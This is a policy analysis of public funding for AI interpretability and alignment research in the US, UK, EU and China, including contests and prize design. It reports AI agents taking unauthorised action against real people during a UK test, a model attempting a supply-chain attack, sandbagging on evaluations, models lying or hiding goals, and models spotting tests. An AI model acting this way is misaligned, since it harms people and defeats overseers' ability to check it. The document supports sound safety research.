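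### How the sums compare

AI Forge has a budget of $40 million, according to a statement by the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. The statement doesn't give the period this budget covers, and the programme may receive more money later. The full $40 million would fund 26 projects at the $1.5 million cap.

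| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| National Deep Inference Fabric | $9 million |
| AI Forge | $40 million |
| Energy Department's spending on the Genesis Mission, first year | $434 million |
| NSF's spending on AI | more than $700 million a year |
| Department of War's spending on the Genesis Mission, fiscal 2026 and 2027 | more than $1.5 billion |
| Genesis Mission, as announced in July 2026 | more than $5 billion |

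The Genesis Mission is a national programme to use AI in scientific research. The total comes from the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), and the military share from MyChesCo's *Department of War Commits $1.5 Billion to AI Research Initiative*. The rows probably overlap, because the departments' contributions should be part of the $5 billion. They also leave out a good deal of federal AI research, including most of DARPA's work, so adding them up would not give a federal total. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* gives a figure of more than $2 billion for the agency's investment under a campaign that began in 2018.

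NSF's figure comes from its *Super Intelligence*, but NSF now uses that phrase for AI in general, so the title doesn't mean that NSF is spending $700 million a year on the dangers of superhuman AI. NSF adopted the phrase after President Trump issued an executive order on "super intelligence" in September 2026. CAISI has also changed its name, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

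AI Forge is less than 1% of the size of the Genesis Mission, and only part of it is for interpretability. If that part were a third, in line with the first list of challenges, it would come to about $13 million. UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science* reports that the Energy Department recently awarded 12 Genesis grants worth $159 million, an average of about $13 million each. One will fund AI to design and control particle accelerators. By this rough estimate, the government is spending as much on an average Genesis project as on all the interpretability research in its main programme on the subject.

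AI Forge is also smaller than its predecessor, DARPA's first explainable AI programme. DARPA budgeted $62.3 million for that programme over three years, not adjusted for inflation, and all of it went to explainability. AI Forge's $40 million is also small compared with private funding. It is about a quarter of Goodfire's latest funding round and about a ninth of what Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026 alone.

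Judging by these figures, interpretability does not appear to be a leading priority for the US government. The White House named it as one of three subjects in a single item of a long plan, and funding so far has been similarly limited. A small budget can still pay for important work, as the $9 million for NDIF did.

The planned fall in overall federal research funding in 2027 weakens the funding position. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the charter for a July hearing, included a key question about how the budget reflects the priorities of NSF and NIST. A university team depends on more than one grant, and a one-year award from AI Forge can't replace a cancelled five-year grant that paid for its students. If NSF funds its share of AI Forge by cutting other AI grants, some of the apparent increase will not be new money.

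### Reliable weapons and catastrophic risk

The official purpose of the funding is still to encourage the adoption of AI, as it was when DARPA first funded explainable AI. In the Action Plan, the White House wanted breakthroughs in interpretability so that the country could use AI systems "to their fullest potential in high-stakes national security domains". DARPA similarly hopes that AI Forge will let officials deploy AI with "justified confidence", a phrase the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence used in 2021. Of the 13 government sponsors on AI Forge's website, 11 are military or intelligence bodies.

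The research could still help prevent catastrophe. DARPA's guide addresses several of the relevant dangers, mostly in the control strand. DARPA acknowledges there that an agent's learned goals may diverge from what its operator wants, and that an "AI scientist" might go rogue and cause physical harm. It asks for tests for deception, and for estimates of the risk of rare catastrophic failures instead of average performance. It also acknowledges that capable agents can game a test once they detect that they are in one. NSF adds the longer-term aim of keeping "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems".

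Some people who work on AI safety have welcomed the programme for this reason. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it "a crucial step" towards getting alignment research into government and military use.

The two aims diverge when the council has to choose between projects. Suppose a military AI system fails in 500 of every 10,000 uses (the figures are invented). One method would prevent 400 of those failures but couldn't detect a hidden goal. Another would prevent only 50 but halve the chance of missing a model with a hidden goal. A commander would reasonably prefer the first method because it saves lives every week. Someone trying to avert a catastrophe would prefer the second, even if nobody ever saw it prevent one.

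DARPA and people worried about losing control of AI may also disagree about whether to use a system at all. In several challenges, DARPA asks for safeguards that don't reduce a mission's effectiveness. In one, it says that the benefits of AI that keeps learning during a mission outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to deal with the resulting security problems. Someone worried about losing control might conclude from the same problems that nobody should deploy such a system yet, but DARPA didn't ask researchers whether to deploy it.

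AI Forge concentrates on systems that the armed forces and intelligence agencies will use, but some of the most dangerous models may be ones that a company is still testing or uses only for its own research. The programme can reduce the risk from those models only if their developers adopt its methods. The open licences allow this, and DARPA hopes that its early research will persuade companies to invest in the same problems. Their response will depend partly on what the teams test. A method that has found a hidden goal in a frontier model would interest Anthropic or OpenAI much more than one that has only predicted when a drone will misread a photograph.

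## How do other governments fund it?

The closest foreign counterpart to AI Forge is the Alignment Project, a grant fund led by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government. The fund has awarded £27 million (about $36 million), nearly as much as AI Forge's $40 million budget, although the British economy is about an eighth the size of the American one. The European Union and China also fund research on explainable AI, but for different reasons, and they look for different kinds of explanation.

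### Britain's Alignment Project

AISI opened the fund in July 2025 with £15 million. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, warned that misaligned and highly capable AI could act "in ways beyond our ability to control", according to *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* in Transformer, an AI news site. Transformer also estimated that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had put about $12 million into technical alignment and oversight the year before. The British fund was a large addition to that category, which is much narrower than what the donor counts in its own totals for AI safety.

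UK AISI gave researchers six weeks to submit an outline, according to its *How to apply*. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60, fewer than one in thirteen of the applications. It announced the winners in February 2026, less than seven months after opening the fund. By then, new partners had added £12 million.

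According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000. Winners can also get cloud computing and advice from an AISI researcher.

Interpretability is one of several subjects the fund covers. In *Interpretability*, UK AISI asks for better ways to tell when a model is lying. A lie detector may respond to false statements rather than deception. Suppose a user asks a model to write a play in which a doctor insists that smoking is healthy. The line is false, but the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. In another conversation, the same model might mislead a user with carefully chosen true statements. Such a detector would flag the play and miss the deception. AISI therefore wants to know whether researchers can separate a model's intention to deceive from its beliefs about what is true.

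It also asks whether every powerful model would have to use the same mechanism to deceive people. If so, a detector for that mechanism could catch kinds of lie missing from its training examples. If not, inspectors might need a different detector for each kind and could never be sure they had them all.

Some of AISI's questions are about future models, which might do much of their reasoning in their activations, without writing any words. It's unclear how researchers would then label the features in a sparse autoencoder, since the labels now come from text. Future models may also use concepts that people find alien. To prepare for this, AISI suggests trying current methods on programs that already surpass people in one area, such as chess.

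AISI gives no separate total for interpretability. One of the three projects it described when announcing the grants is closely related to explanation. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI, in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. This written reasoning could be more faithful than what an ordinary model writes for itself, because the checker has to rely on the words it receives. But the approach would fail if the two parts learned to hide messages in innocent-looking text. The other two projects apply economics to AI control and try to make training results more predictable.

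Ministers have also presented the fund as a way to encourage people to use AI, much as the US government does with AI Forge. In the UK government's announcement *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption". The announcement also warns that powerful models could become difficult to control without progress on alignment.

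In February, AISI promised a second round for summer 2026. By August, AISI said on its website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. It is too early to judge the first round, since at least one of its grants lasts two years. But a university that hires someone on a two-year grant can't plan for the third year if the fund may not reopen.

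AISI also has a smaller Challenge Fund, which it opened in March 2025 for universities and nonprofits in Britain and abroad. The fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, mainly for work on misuse and the security of AI systems. According to the timetable in UK AISI's *Grants*, successful applicants could expect a decision in about eight to ten weeks. Applicants have to propose research that "would not otherwise occur", but they have an obvious reason to claim that their work meets this condition.

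### Researchers inside the government

AISI has tried to overcome outsiders' lack of access to frontier models by hiring its own researchers and negotiating access for them. *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a 2026 job advertisement from UK AISI, describes a Model Transparency team that studies how to keep tests and monitoring reliable as models become harder to understand. The team uses behavioural tests as well as probes, sparse autoencoders and other interpretability methods. AISI offers its staff access to several frontier models before release, and the team can read written reasoning from more than one company's models.

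UK AISI's reason for this work is similar to the catastrophic-risk argument for funding explainable AI. *Our Research Agenda*, which the institute published in May 2025, warned that models "may increasingly be able to autonomously cause catastrophic harms". The institute planned to develop linear probes for deception and compare them with methods that don't need access to a model's internals.

AISI and the research nonprofit FAR.AI made that comparison in a game about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. A government could wrongly judge a model safe to release if the model hid its ability to plan a cyberattack. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a red team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A blue team then tried to identify those models. UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, from December 2025, reports ten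 detection methods.

The blue team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Methods based only on behaviour failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model convincingly. Linear probes were more promising, but simple probing was also vulnerable to behaviours trained into the models. The game used only five models, so it can't show how often each method would fail in practice. Still, companies have little reason to pay for discouraging results like this one.

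The team can get its findings to decision-makers because it reviews companies' safety arguments before they release models, and reports to British officials and allied governments. It recently tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, according to *Joseph Bloom's Shortform*. Bloom, who leads the team, argues that government researchers have better incentives than a company's staff because they can't have significant conflicts of interest. He admits that junior members may want to impress companies they hope to work for later.

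However, AISI's access depends on companies' goodwill. A post in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models as voluntary. A company that disliked the team's findings might share less next time.

Pay may be another constraint, because AISI has to compete with AI companies for researchers. The team expected to hire most people at £85,000 to £95,000 a year. That is quite cheap for AISI, since an average Alignment Project grant would cover a £90,000 salary for five years, before pensions and other costs.

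Running frontier models inside a government also brings risks. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine test of hacking skills. In October it published an investigation into why one of the models involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a software supply-chain attack. An outside grantee would probably have had to wait for Anthropic to explain the model's behaviour.

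The team also studies whether its own job will get harder. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

### Proof instead of explanation

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research, has a programme that tries to make understanding the model unnecessary. The programme's budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, more than twice the Alignment Project's.

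The programme builds tools for formal verification. An AI writes software together with a proof that the software meets a specification written by people, and a small trusted program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI.

David "davidad" Dalrymple, who set up the programme, gave the example of a firewall, which controls what traffic can enter a network. Engineers normally test a firewall with sample traffic, so an AI could cheat by writing one that handles only the samples correctly. A proof covers every possible message, but only for the requirements people put in the specification. A verified firewall might therefore still admit an attacker who had stolen an employee's password. The proof also wouldn't show whether the AI had hidden goals.

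ARIA has changed the programme considerably since 2025. It had planned to give £18 million (DevelopmentAid, *Safeguarded AI Programme*, 2025), nearly a third of the budget, to a single team that would develop the machine learning that the tools needed. ARIA cancelled the award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had advanced faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities he wanted to fund would probably arrive soon without ARIA's help. He also thought ARIA would, more likely than not, have rejected every applicant.

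ARIA concluded that companies would do the work anyway, so it redirected its effort to tools they were less likely to build. The decision was quick, which suits a fast-moving field, but teams that had spent months preparing bids lost their chance.

ARIA also dropped a planned second phase of projects on uses such as energy grids and supply chains. One first-phase team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA let the existing projects finish but turned to cybersecurity, where it thought the need was most urgent. Nora Ammann took over from Dalrymple as director, and ARIA published a new plan in May 2026. Until 1 July it invited teams to build and verify security-critical components, or to try to break them.

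### The European Union

The European Commission has a research call devoted to explainability and robustness. The first version, worth €30 million, was due to open in November 2023. The Commission cancelled it that month, according to Ideal-ist, a service for applicants, and later issued a new version under a different number.

The new version is the European Commission's *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)*. The Commission wants AI that can explain its conclusions in a way that is "meaningful to the user" and can indicate when it has reached the limits of what it does reliably. It acknowledges that current methods usually can't explain the output of generative AI. It suggests approaches such as combining neural networks with explicit rules and adapting large existing models. It accepts some loss of accuracy in return for explainability, much as DARPA did in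 2016.

The Commission funds this work to promote trust, safety in real-world use and respect for people's rights. It asks teams to include experts from the industries that would use the AI and, where appropriate, social scientists who can address racial and gender bias. Teams have to measure their progress and share results through a common European platform. FASI's *HORIZON-CL4-2024-HUMAN-03-02* (2025), a listing of the call, includes better explanations of generative models among the expected outcomes. A project could meet these aims by helping a nurse understand a diagnosis, even if it didn't make hidden goals in frontier models any easier to find.

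More recent European calls are larger but less specific. In January 2026 the Commission opened two calls worth a combined €307.3 million. The larger, worth €221.8 million, covers trustworthy AI along with robotics, quantum technology, photonics and virtual worlds, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU invests over €307 million in artificial intelligence and related technologies* (2026). Explainability could receive a large share of that money or almost none.

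The EU's main AI law, the AI Act, also creates demand for explanations. For example, it classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the developer must make the software transparent enough for a bank to interpret its output. If the bank refuses an applicant because of that output, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This gives banks a reason to buy explanation tools and companies a reason to develop them.

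Banks need to explain their decisions to applicants and loan officers. A bank could meet an applicant's request with a short list of factors, but the earlier experiment with religious affiliation showed how such a list can omit a factor that changed the decision. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. This requirement is closer to the concern about catastrophe, but developers can meet much of it by testing how models behave, so it gives them less reason to study how the models work internally.

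It is hard to say how much research the Act has caused, because the Commission's call mentions European "rights and obligations" only in passing and many explainability projects would have made sense without the law.

### China

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) has a long-running plan whose English title is "Interpretable and Generalizable Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence Methods". It is one of 17 major research plans in NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026), a summary for applicants.

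The foundation's stated reason is national competition. NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划 2026 年度项目指南* (2026), the guide for the 2026 round, says the plan should support China's dominant position in international science and technology. It lists poor explainability, poor robustness and dependence on large amounts of data as basic weaknesses of deep learning. It does not mention catastrophic risk.

The 2026 round will fund about five projects at 2 million yuan each and about four at 3 million to 5 million yuan each. The total is 22 million to 30 million yuan, or roughly $3 million to $4 million, for direct costs. Applicants had less than three weeks in March to apply. They needed a senior professional title and experience in basic research, and postdoctoral researchers and students were not eligible. Projects run from January 2027 to December 2029.

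Four years earlier, the plan was larger and kept closer to the subject in its title, explainable and general AI methods. NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南* aimed to open the black box of deep learning by combining learning with explicit rules. It offered 20 to 25 small grants and 6 to 8 larger ones, worth 34 million to 44 million yuan in total. Topics included the theory of how networks learn, AI that combines data with human knowledge, and defences against hidden triggers in models.

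Most of the 11 subjects for 2026 are uses of AI in science and industry, such as designing fusion reactors, reading pathology slides and developing aircraft engines. Only one is mainly about why large models behave as they do. Researchers on that project will study training, including why performance improves predictably with size, why errors sometimes jump, and why a network memorises an answer instead of reasoning towards it.

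This could help anyone who wants to know how a dangerous trait develops, but the foundation mainly wants guidance on training models and designing better ones. If it funds one project for each of the four larger subjects, this subject will receive 3 million to 5 million yuan (about $400,000 to $700,000) over three years.

### Where the designs differ

The sums below use rough exchange rates of $1.35 to the pound, $1.17 to the euro and 7 yuan to the dollar.

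| Programme | Sum | In dollars | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | $80 million | Safe use of AI in critical systems |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | $36 million | Control of advanced AI, and public trust |
| EU explainability call, cancelled version | €30 million | $35 million | Trust and people's rights |
| NSFC plan, 2026 round | 22–30 million yuan | $3–4 million | National competitiveness |

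The figures aren't fully comparable because the Chinese plan has other annual rounds, the British sums cover several years, and the Alignment Project includes money from companies and charities.

Britain is the only one of these funders that both gives outside grants and has a documented government team studying the internals of AI models. The grants can support researchers who are unlikely to join AISI, such as an economist at Yale, while AISI's staff can examine models that those researchers will never see. If a grantee develops a lie detector for AI using an open model, AISI could test it on an unreleased frontier model.

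China's one project on training must test its findings on models with at least 1 billion parameters. The US National Deep Inference Fabric was built to give academics access to models more than 100 times that size. Findings about the smaller models may not hold for frontier models.

NSFC sets numerical targets for many of its projects. One project's simulations of the physical world may violate constraints such as the conservation of energy no more than 5% of the time. None of the targets measures whether an explanation is accurate. AISI's sandbagging game was a more relevant test, because the researchers knew which models were hiding something and an opposing team was trying to fool the detectors.

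The funders also differ in how well they can respond to fast progress. China's new projects will run until the end of 2029, which could be too late if the AI Futures Project's forecast is right. ARIA, by contrast, has already dropped work that AI companies seemed likely to do first.

### Money across borders

The Alignment Project is the best-documented case of joint funding. Its 16 backers include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, as well as four companies (OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic) and several charities and investors.

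Canada takes part in the British-led project by funding its own researchers, so its research money stays in the country. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme funds four of them, two of whom work with Amii, an AI institute in Alberta (Amii, 2026).

Britain also pays for work in countries that don't contribute. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, has a British government grant for five full-time researchers over two years. They will study whether models can tell when someone is testing them, the problem that made Claude Opus 4.6's good behaviour in the blackmail test hard to interpret. Germany isn't among the project's public backers, though it signed a joint statement on AI safety with Britain in June 2026. AISI and its Australian counterpart also agreed in May to share research findings.

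Funding the research lets Britain choose the questions and build relationships with the researchers. British taxpayers therefore get something in return, even though Germany would also benefit without paying.

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total. The announcements don't give separate figures for Canada, Australia or the other companies. OpenAI's contribution gives it a stake in a fund that may support research critical of its models. AISI used expert reviewers and a moderation board to assess proposals, which should limit any company's influence.

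The small size of the field creates further overlaps. Bengio sits on the project's advisory board, and LawZero, which he founded, received a grant. AISI's description of the selection process doesn't mention the advisory board, so he may have had no part in the decision. Publishing the conflict-of-interest rules would make this easier to check.

No US or Chinese government body is among the backers, although most of the leading AI companies are in those two countries. The project's winners nevertheless include teams led from Yale, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Stanford. AI Forge, by contrast, would not let a British researcher without US permanent residence lead a project.

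## Which ways of paying suit this research?

Most of the programmes described so far pay by grant, which is a form of push funding because the money comes before the result. With pull funding, such as a prize, the government pays only once someone has produced the result. The Federation of American Scientists recommends both kinds in its memo, as did the Institute for Progress (2025) in its advice on the AI Action Plan. Pull funding may be better value because the government pays nothing for failure, but it requires someone to judge whether a tool really explains a model, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do that.

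### The tools on offer

Grants reward good proposals and good reputations, and researchers keep the money even if the project fails. That suits basic research, whose results nobody can specify in advance. But Yudkowsky warned that reviewers may not be able to tell good work from bad. Watney suggested adding technical experts from industry to review panels, who would spot some hopeless proposals but might also favour work that helps their employers.

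An agency could hold back part of a grant until someone has checked the results. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces AI agents that examine the code and data behind interpretability papers as well as the text. The agents agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. Such a check can show whether an experiment supports its conclusion, but not whether the conclusion is useful.

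With a prize, officials don't have to choose a team in advance. The 2010 America COMPETES Act lets federal agencies offer prizes, and the Institute for Progress thinks they work well "where a clear goal can be specified". One of its examples is the Vesuvius Challenge, which led to an AI model that can read carbonised ancient scrolls from CT scans. That goal was clear because scholars can tell whether the recovered letters form sentences.

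Interpretability results are rarely so easy to check. The institute wants separate prizes for finding circuits, visualising concepts and splitting networks into parts, but a researcher could win with a beautiful picture of a concept that the model never uses. It also proposes a prize for open models that come with proof that they have no back doors (secret triggers that change a model's behaviour), though it acknowledges in the same document that nobody can reliably detect them. Judges would therefore struggle to tell whether an entry deserved the money.

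An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets agreed criteria. Donors have used such promises for vaccines, where a clinical trial can show whether the product works. For interpretability, the institute wants military and intelligence agencies to start by writing "target product profiles", which describe what the agencies need a tool to do. The Federation also suggests that agencies act as the first customer for new interpretability platforms.

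Purchase commitments reward finished products, so they would suit a monitor for a military chatbot better than research on how networks learn. They also fix the criteria early. If an agency promised in 2027 to buy a detector for the kinds of lies that today's models produce, a company could deliver one in 2029 that met every criterion but missed the lies that newer models produce.

Tax credits let a company subtract part of its research spending from its tax bill. The Federation suggests credits both for companies that do or fund interpretability research and for businesses that adopt interpretable AI. Companies choose the projects, so the government needs no reviewers, but it may pay for work that would have happened anyway. In an invented example, a company that already spends $50 million a year on interpretability raises that to $55 million because of a 20% credit. The government gives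 up $11 million in tax for $5 million of extra research.

A tax credit that covered only the increase would cost $1 million. But the company could still relabel ordinary product work as interpretability, and tax inspectors would find it hard to object. Universities and start-ups without profits would gain little, because they owe little or no tax.

The Federation proposes research agreements to address the problem of access. Government security experts would attack an AI system meant for high-stakes use to look for weaknesses. Interpretability researchers would then look for the causes inside the model and help fix them. The company would provide the model, and the government would contribute threat knowledge that companies lack.

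Agencies can already use a flexible type of contract for such partnerships. Watney told Congress in 2023 that the NSF and NIST had recently gained the power to use it, but that agencies often hesitate to use it creatively unless Congress pushes them. The main drawback is that a company can refuse to sign, or agree to study only questions it expects to answer comfortably. The findings may also stay secret, so other developers couldn't use them.

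The Federation's last proposal is that government agencies count a lack of understanding of an AI system as a cost when they compare bids. Suppose one company offers an opaque system for $10 million and another offers a more interpretable one for $12 million (invented figures). If the agency adds $3 million to the opaque bid for the risk of hidden faults, the interpretable system wins. This would reward developers for building understandable systems without needing a research budget.

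But someone has to choose the $3 million figure. Until there is a good way to rank systems by interpretability, a company could win the preference with a chatbot that explains its actions fluently, even if those reasons are false. The preference also can't help when every bidder offers a frontier model that nobody understands. It would work best for jobs such as credit scoring, where interpretable models already exist.

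### Measuring understanding

If an agency paid for the tool whose explanations loan officers found most convincing, developers would compete to make their explanations more persuasive and would have no incentive to make them more faithful. In the experiment on religious affiliation, a letter citing the applicant's debt would have scored well, even though the applicant's religion had changed the decision. A tool that correctly reported the effect of religion might have looked broken.

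A better measure is to change the part of the model named in an explanation, then check whether the output changes as predicted. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which is based on this test. It has four tasks: completing sentences about people, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Researchers develop their methods on public examples, then submit them for scoring on private ones.

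In one half of the benchmark, researchers try to find the circuit that performs a task. The scorers leave the circuit alone and replace everything outside it with activations from a different prompt. They then calculate

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m measures how strongly the model's output favors the right answer over the one that would be right for the other prompt. "Nothing" means the scorers have replaced every part. A score of 1 means the circuit alone favors the right answer as strongly as the whole model does. Anyone could get 1 by naming the whole model as the circuit, so the benchmark repeats the calculation at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and combines the results.

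In the other half, researchers try to find where a model stores a particular idea, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25 = 42, and name the features they think represent it. The scorers then replace the values of those features with their values from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the researchers are right, the model should now answer 32. On Llama 3.1, the largest model in the benchmark, the best method gave the predicted answer in at most 65% of such tests. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the raw numbers in the activations.

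This result would be useful to a funder because it shows that a popular method adds little on these tasks. Competition on the benchmark has also produced better methods. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), successful techniques for finding circuits included combining several methods and discarding parts whose contribution was unstable.

The benchmark is still far from a test for dangerous models. The version of Llama 3.1 it uses has 8 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involves deception. Mueller and colleagues also warn that researchers who keep studying the same tasks may improve only on those. A large prize for the highest score would make this more likely.

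A prize could also reward tools whose explanations match those of human experts. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, using an AI agent that analysed circuits from six published studies. The agent appeared competitive with the experts, but some of the disagreements were due to the experts' errors. For example, one study described a component as attending to the previous token, but that token received the most attention in only 42% of 150 new examples. The model behind the agent, Claude Opus 4.1, also seemed to have memorised at least one of the published answers. Such a prize could therefore penalise a tool for a correct discovery or reward it for recalling a published answer.

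*Agentic-imodels* (2026) uses a cheaper test, in which a language model reads a written description of a simple statistical model and tries to predict how that model will behave. AI agents used this test to develop new kinds of statistical model, which helped other agents analyse data better. The test is hard to pass with a vague description, but it measures whether an AI understands the model, and a human inspector might not understand it. A funder would have to decide whether evidence of an AI's understanding is good enough.

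### A contest to catch lying models

The contest that Schmidt Sciences had planned between red teams and blue teams took place in summer 2026. According to its official page, Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), nine red teams prepared conversations in which AI models sometimes lied. Blue teams built lie detectors, and the organisers ranked them by their average score on conversations the blue teams had never seen. The models ran on the National Deep Inference Fabric.

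The organisers counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the answer the model consistently gave when it was not under pressure to lie. Some blue-team detectors could use only the conversation and the model's answers to their questions. Others could also use the model's internals, so the contest tested how much access to the internals improved detection.

The organisers paid the red teams for their work and offered the blue teams prizes. Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, the call for proposals, offered each red team $10,000 at the start, up to $2,000 for computing, and another $15,000 for conversations that met an agreed specification. The nine red teams therefore received at most $243,000, about five times the $50,000 prize pool for the blue teams. Spending more on the test than on the prizes is sensible when a good test is the scarcer thing.

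EleutherAI, a research group that entered the contest, has published a detailed account of it. A detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random lie above a random honest reply, so guessing scores 50%. On the practice data, the group's detector scored 92.6% using only text and 94.5% when it also used the model's internals. A rival team finished slightly higher in both categories, at about 95% and 97%. Using the internals added only about two percentage points for either team.

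One reason is that many of the lies were false statements of fact, such as that Fiji is a brand of bottled water and not a country. A second AI model could catch these by fact-checking. One of the two practice sets was so easy that a detector supplied by the organisers scored 96% on it, but the same detector did only slightly better than guessing on the other.

EleutherAI showed that AI judges can score well at spotting lies without any evidence of lying. It collected 120 trivia questions, half of which a model could answer, and paired each with the same reply, which said that the model was sorry but didn't know. Three AI judges still scored between 66% and 76% at identifying the lies, apparently because models tend to be able to answer the same questions. A judge could therefore label a reply a lie whenever it could answer the question itself. This method would fail on lies about a model's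 own goals, which are the lies an inspector would care about most.

Probes that read the models' internals had a different weakness. EleutherAI tested five of them on a wide range of conversations, and each one rated lies as more honest than the truth in at least one kind of conversation. Similarly, detectors in Anthropic's experiments scored 95% on familiar kinds of lie but only about 70% to 75% on new ones. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports a fall in score from 99% to 67%.

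A government that paid for results on familiar lies could therefore spend its whole budget on a detector that did little better than guessing when a model lied in a new way. Keeping the test conversations secret, as the contest did, is the right defence. But ranking detectors by average score is risky. Suppose one detector scores 99% on three kinds of lie and 51% on a fourth, while another scores 85% on all four. The first wins on average, by 87% to 85%, but a model could evade it by telling the fourth kind of lie. For safety, a funder should probably base payment on a detector's worst score as well as its average.

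Even a secret test needs correct answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that models that researchers train to lie often don't hold the beliefs the researchers assume. If a model has come to believe the false statement it was trained to make, a detector that classifies it as honest is right but loses points. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that, after a correction to the contest organisers' software in late July, it was unclear whether some official readings of models' internals had included the extra training that made those models lie.

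These problems are good reasons to repeat the contest at small scale before offering a large prize. Future rounds could also test something closer to a release decision. The contest was about detecting whether a particular reply was a lie, but an inspector needs to know whether a model is hiding something. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) describes a game of that kind, in which a red team trained two similar models, one with a hidden harmful behaviour, and a blue team had to work out which one it was.

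A contest can also waste effort when teams keep their work secret. Thirty teams signed up for the 2026 contest, but only 19 submitted anything to the leaderboards, and the teams had little contact with each other. EleutherAI learned more from a short talk with a rival after the contest than from the previous two weeks of work. It suggests two-week rounds, each ending with prizes and published methods, so that teams can build on each other's ideas.

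### How large a prize must be

Suppose a government offers a prize for a reliable deception detector (all the figures here are invented). Three equally matched teams would each have to spend $6 million, and there is a 20% chance that anyone succeeds. Each team has a third of that chance, or 1 in 15. Entry pays on average only if

prize × 1/15 > $6 million

which means that the prize must exceed $90 million. That is more than twice the budget of AI Forge. A commercial use for the detector would help. If the winner also expected to earn $30 million from selling it, a prize of just over $60 million would be enough.

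The government would pay the $90 million one time in five, so the average cost would be $18 million, the same as the teams' combined spending. But it might have to set aside the full amount for years, and each team would lose $6 million 14 times out of 15. Few universities could take that risk. If the teams wanted average winnings of twice their costs to compensate for the risk, the prize would have to be $180 million, and its average cost would double to $36 million.

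Combining a prize with grants reduces the risk. If grants covered half of each team's costs, the government would spend $9 million on grants, and the prize would need to be only $45 million. If teams wanted twice their remaining costs, the prize would be $90 million, and the prize and grants together would cost an average of $27 million instead of $36 million.

Splitting the work into stages can save more money. Suppose each team can spend $1 million to find out whether the idea is workable, and there is a 40% chance that it is. If so, each team spends the other $5 million, with a 50% chance that one of them succeeds. The overall chance of success is still 20%, but if the idea is unworkable, each team stops after spending $1 million. The table assumes that teams enter if they break even on average.

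| Way of paying | Most the government could pay | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single prize | $90 million | $18 million |
| Grants for half the costs, plus a prize | $54 million | $18 million |
| Prize in two stages | $37.5 million | $9 million |
| Grants to all three teams | $18 million | $18 million |
| Grants in two stages | $18 million | $9 million |

In the two-stage prize, the teams share $7.5 million if the idea proves workable, and the final winner gets $30 million. Staging halves the average cost of grants as well as prizes, because nobody spends the last $15 million on an unworkable idea. Staging is therefore no reason to prefer a prize, but a prize is open to teams that officials would never have chosen, and it doesn't pay for effort that leads nowhere. The case for staged grants is stronger when, as here, the judges might give the prize to the wrong detector.

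Agencies already pay in stages. In 2026 DARPA awarded a small prize, in two rounds, for software that helps trace biological threats. A national laboratory prepared all the test data, so DARPA had a trusted set of answers, which the lie-detection contest partly lacked. The NSF's new $1.5 billion X-Labs programme also pays in stages, but with larger sums. Its leaders explain in *A New Model for Science Funding* (Ruiz, 2026) that it funds teams instead of individual projects, and that each team starts with a phase of about nine months in which it must make some technical progress. A team studying interpretability could use that time to show that its method beats a linear probe on hidden data.

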